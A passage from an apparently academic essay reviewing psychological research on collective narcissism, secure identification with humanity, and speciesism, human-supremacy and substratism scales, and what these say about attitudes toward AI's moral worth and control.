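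Another test is whether answers to the two sets of statements cluster separately. They did in the survey of 570 Poles, which used five narcissism statements and four satisfaction statements. However, the first dimension accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation in answers and the second for only about 12 per cent, just above the usual threshold for counting it. In the refugee surveys, a model with separate factors for the two attitudes also fit better than one that merged them. But the merged model also combined beliefs about refugees with hostility to them, so we can't tell which merger made it fit poorly.

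Federico (2022), in *Collective Narcissism as a Basis for Nationalism*, found that collective narcissism was associated with nationalism while satisfaction with the group was unrelated to it, both at a single time and when the same people answered repeatedly. This is good evidence that the two questionnaires measure different things, but it doesn't show that the two attachments have opposite effects. Other longitudinal studies that Golec de Zavala reviews found that people with high self-esteem later became more satisfied with their group, and that satisfied people later had higher self-esteem. So Daniel's attachment could be partly a cause of his contentment as well as a result of it, which makes step 4 of the selective argument harder to test.

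Experiments could give stronger evidence. If researchers can raise one attachment while the other stays the same or falls, people must have at least two attitudes. Experiments in which people recalled having or lacking control suggest this, as do experiments in which criticism of the group provokes only people high in collective narcissism. But if the researchers adjust each score for the other before comparing the groups, they are still comparing residuals. A change in the raw scores would be the most convincing result.

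Relative weight analysis is another way to compare overlapping measures, and it doesn't rely on residuals. It gives each measure a share of what the two jointly explain. *The nation and the self* (2026), a preregistered study of 57 countries and regions, used it to examine how national identity and national narcissism relate to social belonging. Both were associated with a greater sense of belonging, national identity more strongly. The link for national identity was fairly stable across cultures, but the link for national narcissism was stronger in collectivistic countries than in individualistic ones.

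This supports the distinction, because two measures of the same thing would be unlikely to respond so differently to culture. But it doesn't support a simple contrast between a healthy attachment and a harmful one. The shares in a relative weight analysis can't be negative, so they could not have shown opposite effects, but the study also reported the direction of each link, and both were positive. In Golec de Zavala's survey of 569 Poles, collective narcissism and satisfaction had opposite links with feeling socially connected once their overlap was partialled out. The two studies differed in countries, measures and analysis, so neither refutes the other. But national narcissists elsewhere feel, on the whole, that they belong, which is the opposite of what someone generalising from the Polish survey would have expected.

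### Two beliefs or two kinds of identity

Golec de Zavala and Cichocka wrote the 2013 paper together, but they now interpret such results differently. Golec de Zavala thinks collective narcissism and in-group satisfaction are two beliefs that people can hold about the same identity. Dyduch-Hazar and Mrozinski follow this account, though they acknowledge an alternative. In 2024, Golec de Zavala also described collective narcissism as one aspect of identification with a group, so her position is closer to Cichocka's than it may sound.

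Baba, Cichocka and Cislak distinguish two kinds of identity. A secure identity is a genuine attachment to the other members of one's group, while a defensive identity is one people use to meet their own need to feel good about themselves. On this account, an ordinary identification questionnaire measures a mixture of the two, and partialling is an attempt to separate them.

Partialling therefore serves a different purpose in each account. If there are two beliefs, each questionnaire already measures one of them, and partialling only shows what each belief predicts when the other is held constant. The residual need not correspond to anything in a person's mind. If there are two kinds of identity, the secure residual is supposed to be the best available measure of something real that no raw score captures, so objections to residuals are much more serious for that account.

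The difference also matters for debunking. Suppose Ruth becomes convinced that low self-esteem led her to believe humanity lacks recognition, and she gives up that belief. If she held two separate beliefs, she can remain as glad to be human as before. But if her gladness was itself partly defensive, some of it should disappear along with the grievance. Partial correlations can't settle this, because they would be the same in both cases. Psychologists would have to follow people like Ruth and see whether their gladness survives when their resentment fades.

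### What the coefficients say about one person

Suppose Ruth fills in both questionnaires about humanity, and the findings about nations carry over. Her two scores don't give her a residual until someone compares her with other people, and the residual depends on who those people are. Say she is one standard deviation above average in collective narcissism and one and a half above average in satisfaction. If the two measures correlate at .69, as among the 570 Poles, she is almost exactly as narcissistic as her satisfaction predicts. If they correlate at only .24, as in the American sample mentioned earlier, she is clearly more narcissistic than predicted. Her answers are the same in both cases, so it would be odd if her attachment were debunked in one and not the other.

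Even with the right comparison group, we could infer little about her from the coefficients. A partial correlation of .28 leaves about 92 per cent of the differences in negative emotion among equally satisfied people unexplained. If scores follow a bell curve, a guess that someone with an above-average residual also has above-average negative emotion for her level of satisfaction would be right about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Negative emotion also isn't the same as a distorted judgement about AI, so even when the guess was right, a debunker would still have to show the distortion.

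A debunker can fairly say that, among people who are equally glad to belong to a group, those with more of a grievance tend to be more hostile to outsiders. That gives her a reason to ask whether Ruth has a grievance and whether it affects her views on AI, but to answer, she would have to look at Ruth's actual reasons and at what changes Ruth's mind. She also can't tell Daniel that his attachment is sound just because people with high secure residuals are tolerant on average. His residual may be high only because his resentment is a little lower than expected for someone with his level of pride.

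## Whether people can be attached to humanity in these two ways

Collective narcissists believe that others fail to appreciate their group, and those others are usually easy to identify. Poles can resent Germans, and supporters of one football club can resent supporters of another. But until recently, only humans could admire humanity or look down on it. If no outsider can deny humanity credit, Ruth's grievance may not make sense, and selective debunking would have nothing to debunk.

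The difficulty appears when one adapts the Collective Narcissism Scale to humanity. One of its statements is that few people seem to understand the group's importance. If the group is humanity, this means that few people understand how important people are. Someone could believe that, but she would be criticising her own group rather than outsiders.

### Who could refuse humanity its credit

AI systems are the obvious outsiders, but Ruth can only resent an AI system for failing to appreciate humans if she thinks it has opinions. Many people don't think AI systems have opinions, judging by the low ratings for robot minds in De Freitas's experiments. People do get angry with machines they know to be mindless, but a man who swears at a parking machine for rejecting his coins probably doesn't think it owes him respect.

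People who praise AI at humans' expense are more likely targets, because they write the headlines that make Ruth angry. She may see a journalist who announces that doctors are obsolete as a deserter, much as a patriot might see a compatriot who keeps saying that everything works better abroad. But not everyone who objects to his article is defending humanity's image, since a doctor may object because it is wrong about medicine.

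Ruth could also resent people who despise humanity, such as those who think the planet would be better off without us or who would welcome AI as our successor. But Daniel would probably object to them too, because they may act on those views. Anger at them is therefore poor evidence of collective narcissism, unless it is just as strong when they are harmless. A hermit who writes poems insulting humanity threatens nobody, so only someone who cares about humanity's image has much reason to be angry with him.

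(Religious people have always had an outside audience in God, but a believer who thought that God underrated humans would be unusual.)

*the fourth humiliation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the phrase "collective narcissism" for humanity's pride in its own intelligence. It suggests that this pride is why the idea of superintelligence (AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task) hurts so much. The title alludes to Freud, who thought that Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis had each wounded human self-love. As evidence, the essay points out that people invent tests to separate humans from machines, then invent new ones whenever a machine passes.

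This may be wounded pride, but people also replace a test when they find that a machine can pass it without the ability it was meant to measure. Teachers do the same with exam questions whose answers students have memorised. The essay's idea also differs slightly from the psychologists'. When Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, people learned they were less special than they had thought, but nobody was refusing them credit. Someone hurt in this way by superintelligence needs humanity to be the best, whether or not anyone says so. That is closer to distinctiveness threat than to a grievance about recognition.

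So collective narcissism about humanity is possible, but its targets are probably other people more often than machines.

### Generations as a test case

Psychologists have already applied the concept of collective narcissism to some very large groups. In *Us Versus Them*, Karakula, Marchlewska and colleagues (2026) studied generational narcissism, or collective narcissism about one's own generation. They asked 402 British adults and 799 Polish adults to rate five statements, including "People of my generation deserve special treatment". Three more statements measured identification with one's generation, including one about having a lot in common with others of the same age.

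The questionnaire worked reasonably well for such a broad group. Among the British participants, answers to the five statements were fairly consistent (.83 on the usual index), and narcissism correlated with identification at .54. In the first Polish survey, the correlation was only .32.

Participants also used a picture of an ape evolving into a human to mark how evolved they considered younger people, older people and their own generation. Among British participants who identified equally with their generation, those higher in generational narcissism rated both younger and older people as less evolved. The effects were small (standardised coefficients of .16 and .14), and the raw correlation for older people was only .07. In a second survey in Poland, generational narcissism predicted slightly lower ratings of younger people but not of older people.

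More surprisingly, the Poles who were more narcissistic about their generation later rated that generation as slightly less evolved too, while those who identified with it more strongly later rated it as more evolved. Karakula and colleagues warn that these results are correlational, and that with their method, lasting differences between people can look like changes over time. But if something similar is true of humanity, Ruth may fit the line by Edna St. Vincent Millay that Jarrett (2009) quotes in *Do you love humanity?*, "I love humanity but I hate people". She may be proud of the cathedrals and still despise most of the people she meets on the bus.

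The size of humanity is therefore no obstacle to collective narcissism, since people can feel that the world undervalues their generation, which consists of millions of strangers. But a generation has critics outside it, such as older people who call it lazy and younger people who call it selfish. Generational narcissism doesn't show that people can feel the same way about humanity, which includes all of its critics.

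### Feeling part of humanity

A secure attachment doesn't need an audience, so it should be easier to extend to humanity. Psychologists already have a well-known measure of something similar, the Identification With All Humanity scale, which Sam McFarland, Matthew Webb and Derek Brown published in 2012. It measures how much people feel part of, and concerned for, humans everywhere. It has nine questions, such as how close people feel to a group, how often they call it "we", and how much they want to help members in need. People answer each question three times, about their community, their country and "all humans everywhere", on a scale from 1 to 5.

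The simplest score is the total of the nine answers about all humans, which ranges from 9 to 45. But some people give warm answers about every group, so researchers often adjust the total for how strongly people identify with their country or community, either by partialling or by subtraction.

Subtracting the score for country from the score for humanity can reverse a comparison between two people. Suppose a woman scores 38 for humanity and 42 for her country, while a man scores 30 and 22. Her humanity score is higher, but after subtraction she has −4 and he has 8. If a war then makes her more patriotic, her adjusted score will fall even though she cares about humanity as much as before.

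There are several reasons not to treat a high score on the scale as a sign of secure identification with humanity, even though high scorers resemble securely attached Poles in some ways. High scorers tend to be less ethnocentric, more concerned about human rights and global poverty, and more supportive of international charities. Securely attached Poles also tended to be more tolerant once researchers had controlled for collective narcissism.

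None of the nine questions is about recognition. Ruth could truthfully answer that she feels close to people everywhere, calls them "we" and wants to help them, and still get angry at the next headline about AI. The usual adjustments don't exclude her either, because they remove loyalty to country and community but not grievance on behalf of humanity.

The tolerance of high scorers is also weaker evidence than it seems. A scale of concern for people everywhere already measures concern for foreigners, whereas questions about being glad to be Polish do not.

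A low score doesn't show insecurity either. Daniel might be very glad to be human but care mainly about his family and his neighbors. He would get a modest score, even though insults to humanity wouldn't bother him.

Jarrett describes another questionnaire, by Michelle Luke and Gregory Maio, which measures "humanity-esteem", or how favourably people regard humanity. One of its ten statements is "On the whole, I am satisfied with the evolution of humanity". Humanity-esteem is closer to in-group satisfaction, but people can admire a group without being glad to belong to it. Daniel might also disagree with the statement after reading a history of the twentieth century, and Ruth might agree with it enthusiastically. So a high score on this questionnaire doesn't show security either.

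### What robots do to human solidarity

People seldom think of themselves as human, because they normally have no other group to compare themselves with. Robots and AI systems could change this. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, argue that a Christian and a Muslim seem much more alike next to a machine. They expected reminders of robot workers to increase "panhumanism", a feeling of closeness to all other humans, and so reduce prejudice between human groups.

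They report six studies. The paper gives a total of 3,312 participants, but its samples add up to 3,022. In the first study, a survey of 181 people, those who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced against immigrants and other groups. However, in at least some of the analyses, the researchers first subtracted each person's average answer from each of their answers. This alone can create negative correlations, because anyone whose answer about robots is above their own average must have other answers below it.

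The experiments provide better evidence:

- 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking more and more jobs or that they would never be able to do most of them. Those who read the first would refuse to live near an average of 0.38 out of four groups, compared with 0.59 for the others.
- 599 people rated from 1 to 100 how they would feel about members of four groups in various roles, for example an immigrant as their doctor. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and they rated the human groups about 8 points higher.
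- 729 people shared out bonuses in an imaginary community. They gave black workers $4.67 less than white workers when the community was all human, but only $1.29 less when it included robots.

People may respond like this without feeling any closer to humanity. A mother who has to imagine a robot marrying her daughter may find an immigrant son-in-law more acceptable simply by comparison. The same problem affected the experiments in which people rated a human-made painting higher after seeing an AI-labelled one.

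Jackson and colleagues therefore measured panhumanism directly in their last two experiments. In one, 583 people each wrote about the growing robot workforce, a time they had been anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted twelve groups, such as Muslims and right-wing extremists, into a box with themselves or a separate box. Those who wrote about robots put about one more group in their own box, but they were no less prejudiced than the others. The researchers suggest the sorting task may have distracted people from thinking about robots.

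In the other experiment, 607 people chose from six pairs of circles, labelled "You" and "Humanity", that overlapped to different degrees. People who had read about robots chose circles that overlapped more, by about two thirds of a step. They also rated other groups about 5 points higher out of 100. But the text they read included an instruction to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, so some of them may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

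### Less willing to help

Xu, Zhang and Yu reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (2025), which reports eight studies first released as a preprint, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (2024). Two of the studies used existing surveys of more than 26,000 Europeans each. In the better of the two, people who saw robots as more of a threat were slightly less supportive of humanitarian aid, with a correlation of −.15.

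In one experiment, 270 people watched a video of either capable or clumsy robots. Those who saw the capable robots were more worried about humanity's future and agreed less with statements about helping others (5.20 against 5.44 on a scale from 1 to 7). In another, 161 university students wrote about robots either threatening or assisting people, then wrote a letter of encouragement to children in poor areas. The students who had written about threats wrote letters about 40 per cent shorter than the others did.

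Xu and colleagues also gave 400 people articles modelled on the ones Jackson used. Each participant named either someone they considered part of their own group or someone outside it, then said how willing they were to help that person. The article about robots taking jobs made participants less willing to help an outsider (3.76 against 4.26) but did not affect their willingness to help an insider.

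Xu and colleagues suggest that reminders of robots bring people together only when the robots don't seem very threatening. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jackson's article was also about robots taking people's jobs, and its readers became less prejudiced.

The two groups of researchers also measured different things. Jackson's participants mostly said how they felt about broad categories of people, such as immigrants, while Xu's participants said whether they would go to some trouble for others. In the experiment with the articles, the outsider could have been an unpleasant colleague of the same nationality and religion. Both effects could even occur in the same person, who might feel closer to their neighbours during a flood but still keep all their sandbags for their own house.

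Neither result is very secure. Comparison or guesswork might explain the strongest effects in Jackson's experiments. Xu and colleagues consistently found less willingness to help, but the differences were small and most were only just statistically significant. When they used circles like Jackson's, they found no reliable sign that panhumanism explained how the threat affected helping, and the estimate pointed towards less helping, not more.

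Thinking about robots therefore seems able to make people feel a little closer to humanity for a few minutes, at least in American experiments. There is weaker evidence that the spread of AI will make people treat each other better. Jackson and colleagues found that, among 37 countries, explicit prejudice had increased more in those that automated fastest, partly because unemployment had risen. Laid-off workers probably think less about what all humans share than about who has taken the remaining jobs, though the countries also differ in many other ways.

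In surveys of Chinese adults, people who knew more about how AI works identified more with humanity, while people who used more everyday AI products did not. But well-educated or well-travelled people might both know more about AI and identify more with humanity. Even where researchers controlled for such differences, the surveys could not show that knowing more about AI caused people to identify more with humanity.

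The influence might also run the other way, from feeling part of a group to feeling threatened. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) links using "we" instead of "I" to a stronger sense that AI is a threat, and proposes "scope expansion" as an explanation. This may mean that people who think as "we" consider what AI might do to everybody, not only to themselves. A software engineer with a safe job may see little danger in AI until she thinks about her whole town, whether or not she is proud of it.

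These studies suggest that people can treat humanity as a group they belong to, and that machines can make them more aware of belonging. But none measured whether people felt that humanity lacked recognition. When Jackson's participants chose circles that overlapped more, some may have been uniting against a rival, as Ruth would, and others may have noticed how much they share with other people. The worry about humanity's future in Xu's studies doesn't distinguish the two attachments either, because people can worry about humanity's future without feeling that humanity is undervalued.

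### Eight draft statements

To distinguish Ruth from Daniel, psychologists would need a questionnaire that measures both attachments to humanity, and there doesn't seem to be a published one. The untested statements below illustrate what it might contain. People would rate their agreement with each from 1 to 6.

Collective narcissism about humanity:

1. Humanity deserves far more admiration than it gets.
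2. It makes me angry when someone talks as if humans were nothing special.
3. I won't be satisfied until humans get the recognition they are owed.
4. People who are impressed by AI forget how great humans are.

Secure identification with humanity:

1. I am glad to be human.
2. I would be just as glad to be human if nobody thought humans were special.
3. I can hear about the worst things people have done and still feel that I belong with them.
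4. If AI turned out to be better than people at everything I admire, I would still be happy to be human.

None of these statements is about who should make decisions. They leave out the original scale's statement about the group having a major say because a questionnaire that included the opinion researchers wanted to explain would be bound to predict that opinion. The last statement in each list has a milder form of this problem because it mentions AI, so researchers should check that their results hold without it.

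Some people will agree with the narcissism statements for good reasons. An illustrator may think that people who admire AI-made pictures forget the human artists whose work the system learned from, and she may be right. Her agreement would then show that she has a grievance, but not that it is defensive. Researchers could ask her whether acknowledging those artists would satisfy her. If it would, she probably wants fair credit for particular people more than admiration for the species.

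The secure statements have a different weakness. Someone who isn't glad to be human will reject the second and fourth statements, and so will someone who is glad only as long as others are impressed. Researchers could tell these two people apart only by their answers to the first statement. But nearly everyone may agree with that statement, in which case researchers would learn little from it about how people differ.

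Before anyone relied on such a questionnaire, researchers would need to do at least the following:

- Interview people about what they had in mind. If half of them pictured technology executives and the other half pictured God, the first narcissism statement would not mean the same thing to everyone.
- Add statements that people with each attachment should reject, so that those who agree with everything don't get high scores on both lists.
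- Check in several countries that answers to the two lists cluster separately and that people give similar answers a few weeks later.
- Compare the scores with measures of national collective narcissism, individual narcissism and beliefs about the moral worth of humans and other beings. The new questionnaire would be of little use if it only repeated one of these.
- Test whether the scores predict how people react to an insult. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a harmless but contemptuous essay about humanity or a dull essay about something else. The contemptuous essay should anger people with high narcissism scores most, and people with high secure scores should stay fairly calm.

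The last test is the most important because it doesn't depend on people describing themselves accurately. Many people would like to think they don't need anyone's admiration, and Ruth may well be one of them.

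## What speciesism, human-supremacy and substratism scales show

Nobody seems to have tested a questionnaire like this, but psychologists already have several that measure how far people rank humans above animals or machines. These might not measure defensive attachment to humanity, though using one would save a lot of work. Ruth would probably score high on most of them, but so might people who have never felt that humanity lacks recognition. Some people who are very proud of humanity might score low.

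### Ranking humans above animals

The Speciesism Scale measures how much people assign beings different moral worth because of their species. To develop it, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, collected 27 statements, consulted Peter Singer and other experts, had 1,108 Americans rate the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and kept six. The most general is "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", which De Freitas and colleagues later adapted for robots. The others are mostly about what people may do to animals, such as keep them in circuses or trade them like possessions.

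The average score was 3.64, slightly on the side of disagreement. In another sample, 333 people answered twice, four weeks apart, and their two scores correlated at .88, so the attitude seems to be stable. Scores also predicted how much money and time people gave to help animals, and which food they chose, even when the researchers controlled for related attitudes.

None of the six statements mentions anyone who fails to appreciate humans. A cattle farmer could score very high because he makes his living from animals, without ever wondering whether humanity gets enough credit. Ruth might even score low. If she gave up meat years ago and is proud that humans are the only animals who refuse food out of conscience, her pride in humanity would be a reason to disagree with most of the statements.

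Kristof Dhont and Gordon Hodson's measure of human supremacy, the belief that humans are inherently superior to other animals, sounds closer to Ruth's attitude. It also has six statements. One, which Jaeger (2024) quotes in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, is that an animal's life "is just not of equal value" to a human's.

Krings, Dhont and Salmen (2021), in *The Moral Divide Between High- and Low-Status Animals*, gave this measure to 196 British adults, who also rated from 1 to 7 how obliged they felt to show moral concern for 15 animals. People with stronger supremacy beliefs felt less concern for every kind of animal. The correlation was −.48 for animals people eat, such as pigs and chickens, −.40 for companions such as dogs, and −.35 for appealing wild animals such as dolphins.

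People with stronger human-supremacy beliefs also distinguished more sharply between kinds of animals. Those one standard deviation below average in these beliefs rated companion animals 0.69 points above food animals, while those one standard deviation above average rated them 1.34 points above. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for diet and, in a second survey, for a preference for hierarchy among human groups.

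Someone who only wanted humans to rank above other animals would have no particular reason to rank pigs so far below dogs. Krings and colleagues suggest that supremacy beliefs help people justify the existing order, in which they keep dogs as pets and eat pigs. Justifying that order is a different motive from wanting others to admire humanity.

### A preference for hierarchy

Psychologists often attribute speciesism to social dominance orientation, the preference for hierarchy among groups. A typical statement used to measure it is "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". People can agree with this without being loyal to their own group, since they can accept a hierarchy in which their group is near the bottom. The Mexicans who favoured hierarchy but did not feel insulted by the American border wall show how different social dominance orientation is from collective narcissism.

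In a survey of 242 Americans, Caviola and colleagues found a correlation of .42 between speciesism and social dominance orientation. Speciesism also correlated with prejudice against human groups, but most of these correlations shrank when the researchers controlled for social dominance orientation:

| Correlation of speciesism with | Raw | Controlling for social dominance orientation |
|---|---|---|
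| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| Defending society as it is | .25 | .15 |
| Concern for others in distress | −.46 | −.31 |

Caviola and colleagues conclude that a general preference for hierarchy underlies both speciesism and prejudice against people. Dhont, Hodson and Leite (2016), in *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice*, found the same pattern in several samples, with robust support when they combined the samples.

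The drop from .32 to .01 may be weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because partialling can mislead here too. The formula for partial correlations implies that racism and social dominance orientation correlated at about .75 in this sample. The racism questionnaire wasn't especially consistent (.75 on the usual index), so that is close to the highest correlation it could have had with anything. The two questionnaires may therefore have measured much the same attitude. If so, controlling for one would remove most of the other, whether or not a liking for hierarchy causes racism.

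Even if the explanation is right, a liking for hierarchy need not lead people to resist AI. Suppose a man thinks superior groups ought to dominate inferior ones, and becomes convinced that AI systems are superior to humans. To be consistent, he should want them to take control of humanity's course, which would infuriate Ruth. Yet he would score high on social dominance orientation, and probably on the Speciesism Scale too, so a researcher who used either to measure defensive attachment to humanity would group him with Ruth.

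### Whether prejudice crosses species lines

Most of the research linking speciesism to prejudice used students or online volunteers in English-speaking countries. Jaeger tested the link in much more varied samples. His first study used responses to the 2008 European Values Survey from 56,759 people in 46 European countries. They rated on a four-point scale how strongly they agreed that humans were "meant to rule over nature", and picked from a list of fifteen groups those they would not like as neighbours.

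People who did not want a neighbour of another race had 28 per cent higher odds of agreeing more strongly with human rule over nature. For example, if 25 per cent of people without this prejudice agreed strongly, about 30 per cent of those with it would. Controlling for sex, age, education, income, religion and politics reduced the difference in odds to 22 per cent.

The link was weaker for broader kinds of prejudice. A person one standard deviation higher in the number of marginalised groups they rejected, such as immigrants and drug addicts, had 14 per cent higher odds of a stronger answer (12 per cent with the controls). When Jaeger counted all fifteen groups, including heavy drinkers and large families, the figure was 11 per cent (8 per cent with the controls).

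In his second study, 1,566 Dutch adults answered questions about immigrants and about meat. Those more prejudiced against immigrants had more favourable attitudes to meat from conventional farms, felt less shame about it and ate more of it. The correlations ranged from .08 to .22 in size, and eight of the eleven links remained statistically significant after similar controls.

With so many participants, the European result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the link is small, and the statement about nature is an imperfect measure. It resembles the passage in Genesis where God gives humans dominion over the animals, and religious people agreed with it more. In the same analysis, being religious made nearly as much difference as racial prejudice. A churchgoer who believes that God put humans in charge may feel responsible for nature without wanting anyone to praise humanity.

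The people who agreed most with human rule were also somewhat more likely to reject other humans as neighbours, so it is a little odd to treat them as defenders of humanity. This doesn't rule out collective narcissism, because people can be proud of a group and dislike many of its members, as the research on generations suggests. But some of them may mainly picture people like themselves when they think of "humans".

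### Humans first, for everyone or only for humans

These scales can show that people favour humans, but not why. People might think humans matter more because they have more advanced minds, or simply because they are human. In *Humans First*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues compared these explanations in six studies with 2,217 participants.

In the first study, 250 Americans read about cognitively impaired humans and unusually intelligent chimpanzees. The text described a lower and a higher level of mental capacity, and stated that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities and that all of them could suffer equally. The researchers excluded 41 people who nevertheless rated the chimpanzees' minds lower than the humans'. Everyone else then imagined pairs of individuals with a lethal disease and only enough medicine for one.

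When the human and the chimpanzee were both at the higher level, 78 per cent said one should save the human. When the human was at the lower level and the chimpanzee at the higher, 66 per cent still chose the human, 14 per cent chose the chimpanzee, and 20 per cent thought both choices were equally right.

The second study, with 253 people, was about chimpanzees whose minds scientists had enhanced to the human level or beyond. Participants put the human first in 85 per cent of cases when the human had the greater mental capacities, 70 per cent when the two were equal, and 53 per cent when the chimpanzee did. So mental capacity matters a good deal to people, but many favour humans even when they accept the other creature has the better mind. Another study found similar results with extraterrestrial species.

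Participants also cared less about mental capacity when choosing between two humans than between two chimpanzees. In the second study, 62 per cent would save the more capable chimpanzee, but only 51 per cent would save the more capable human, and nearly all the others thought the two choices were equally right.

Ruth favours humans for achievements such as building cathedrals and working out the age of the universe. But most participants in the first study would save a severely impaired human who will never build or discover anything, even if a more capable chimpanzee died as a result. Pride in human achievements doesn't seem to explain this choice. The participants may just have learned that every human life counts.

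*Humans First* also distinguishes two ways of favouring humans because they are human. According to species-relativism, everyone should favour their own species, so a chimpanzee should save a chimpanzee before a human. According to pro-human species-absolutism, humans are worth more, so even a non-human should save a human before one of its own kind. To tell these views apart, the researchers presented the same dilemma with either a human or a non-human choosing whom to save. Many participants thought that each should favour its own species, though some leaned towards the absolute view.

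On the surface, these views match the two attachments. The relativist seems to resemble Daniel because she doesn't claim that humans are better than anyone else. Her view is close to Bernard Williams's idea that humans are more important to us. The absolutist seems to resemble Ruth because he expects outsiders to accept that humans come first, and collective narcissists also think their group deserves special treatment.

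But the match is poor, because an absolutist may be calm and a relativist may be full of grievance. A theologian who believes that only humans have immortal souls will think an alien should save the human, but if the alien saves its friend instead, he may just think it is mistaken. Many football supporters think fans of every club should back their own team, yet are still outraged when a commentator ignores theirs. To find out whether absolutists are defensive, researchers would have to ask how participants *feel* about an alien who doesn't put humans first, as well as what they think it should do.

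Some people with a secure attachment may hold neither view. Daniel might think an enhanced chimpanzee matters as much as he does, and toss a coin to decide which of them gets the medicine. He could still be glad to be human and want people to have a say in how they live.

The two views also have different implications for whether AI systems should decide humanity's course. A relativist thinks everyone should favour their own kind, so if AI systems count as a kind, they should favour AI systems. She therefore has a strong reason not to let them govern, even if she thinks no less of them than of humans. An absolutist thinks AI systems should put humans first, and if he trusts them to do that, he can let them run everything. Absolutists may therefore resist AI authorship less than relativists do, even though their view sounds more arrogant.

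### From animals to machines

Much of the research on the moral worth of AI is modeled on research on attitudes to animals. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans and tested many possible predictors of how much moral consideration respondents gave AI systems. Their measures included support for AI rights and donations to charities.

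The strongest predictors were substratism, identifying as a science-fiction fan, positive emotions towards AI, and techno-animism, the belief that technological objects have something like a spirit. The survey also measured social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy between groups), realistic threat, such as danger to people's jobs or safety, and identity threat, which is mostly distinctiveness threat, but none of these was among the strongest predictors. If people denied AI systems moral worth mainly to protect their own group's position, one would expect threat and social dominance orientation to matter more than being a science-fiction fan.

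The result for substratism is less informative than it looks. Substratism means giving AI systems less moral worth because they are not biological, so we would expect it to predict giving them less moral consideration.

The survey also dates from several years ago, when AI systems were much less capable. Participants attributed more emotional capacity to future systems than to the ones that existed then, which suggests that their answers depended partly on what they thought the technology could do. People who work with today's systems might answer differently.

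In *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024) present a scale meant to measure how strongly people deny that social robots (robots built to interact with people) could have the features they regard as most distinctively human, such as emotions. They ran seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants in total, though four of the studies had 100 people or fewer. Scores correlated with negative attitudes to robots, religiosity and interest in science fiction, among other things.

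High scorers may be protecting human distinctiveness, but as with Millet's participants, their beliefs alone don't show pride. A neuroscientist who thinks feelings require a living body would score high even if she wished she were wrong.

Giger and colleagues cite research on collective narcissism by Hadarics, Szabo and Kende, in which people high in it were more willing to exclude human outsiders from moral concern, partly because they saw those outsiders as threatening and distant from themselves. If the same process applies to humanity as a whole, people who feel that humanity is undervalued should be especially reluctant to give AI systems moral worth. This would be easy to test once someone has a measure of that feeling.

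### The substratism scale

*Substratism* describes the most thorough attempt so far to measure moral bias against AI, in five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. In the first study, participants responded to a large pool of statements. Their answers varied mainly along one dimension, so the researchers kept eight statements and combined them into a single score. They confirmed this structure with new participants in the second and third studies.

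Higher scores predicted favoring humans over AI systems in moral dilemmas and charity donations. Scores also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. So the scale measures something that affects behavior, at least when acting requires little sacrifice.

However, high scorers also put animals before AI systems, which matters a lot for whether the scale could measure defensive attachment to humanity. Someone who would save a dog before an AI system is favouring living things, and may not care especially about humans. A vegan who doesn't think humans rank above other animals could have a very high substratism score and a very low speciesism score, and her substratism score wouldn't reflect a defence of human superiority.

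Substratism also correlated with seeing AI as a threat. On the pride view, people who feel threatened by AI protect themselves by denying that it matters morally. But the causation could run the other way. People who think of AI as a mere machine may find it more alarming as a decision-maker because it has no conscience to appeal to. Familiarity could also explain part of the correlation, since substratism correlated with how people interact with AI. And people have reason to fear a threat to their jobs or safety whether or not they care about humanity's reputation.

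The most important finding for the pride view is that substratism correlated only weakly, or not at all, with other prejudices and their underlying causes. People who look down on one minority are usually more likely to look down on others, and speciesism partly fits this pattern. If resistance to AI were just another prejudice of this kind, people who are prejudiced against immigrants should also tend to be biased against AI systems, but on the whole this tendency seems slight or absent.

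Scores on the substratism scale varied widely, so the low correlation is probably not due to nearly everyone giving the same answers. If all participants had thought that AI systems have no moral worth, for example, substratism couldn't have correlated with anything.

Two opposite tendencies might also cancel out. Some people may be biased against AI because they are biased against outsiders in general, and others because they think all humans are equal. A human-rights lawyer, for example, may say that a refugee matters as much as a judge because both are human. That belief makes her less prejudiced against refugees but gives her no reason to include an AI system. Jackson and colleagues found that reminders of robots can reduce prejudice between human groups, which also suggests that unity among humans and distance from machines can go together. If there are enough people of both kinds, the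 overall correlation will be close to zero even though group feeling affects both.

A more basic limitation is that such correlations explain differences between people, not what people have in common. Nearly everyone learns a first language because of abilities that humans evolved, but those abilities don't explain why some people speak Polish and others Turkish. Similarly, the evolved tribalism that Jaquet describes could make almost everybody favour humans over AI systems without explaining why some do so more than others. The findings are therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that resistance to AI is a trait of prejudiced people than against the idea that it has tribal roots in all of us.

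They also don't tell us much about Ruth, whose grievance is about humanity and not about any group within it. She could be free of racism and sexism and still resent every article that praises a machine. *Substratism* offers little support for calling her attitude ordinary prejudice. A critic could still call it wounded pride, since nobody has looked for that yet.

### Denying worth and keeping control

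Most of these scales measure views on moral worth, which concerns how we should treat AI systems. Whether AI should author humanity's course is a separate question about what AI systems should control, and people can take either side on it whatever they think about moral worth. Even a perfect measure of substratism would therefore not show whether people want humans to keep deciding.

Airline passengers give the autopilot no moral worth, but they are happy to let it fly the plane. Someone might feel the same about an AI system that runs the economy. Denying that it has moral worth could even make her more willing to hand over control, because she wouldn't have to worry about overworking it or about what it wants in return. A person who thought the system could suffer might hesitate to make it govern eight billion people without rest.

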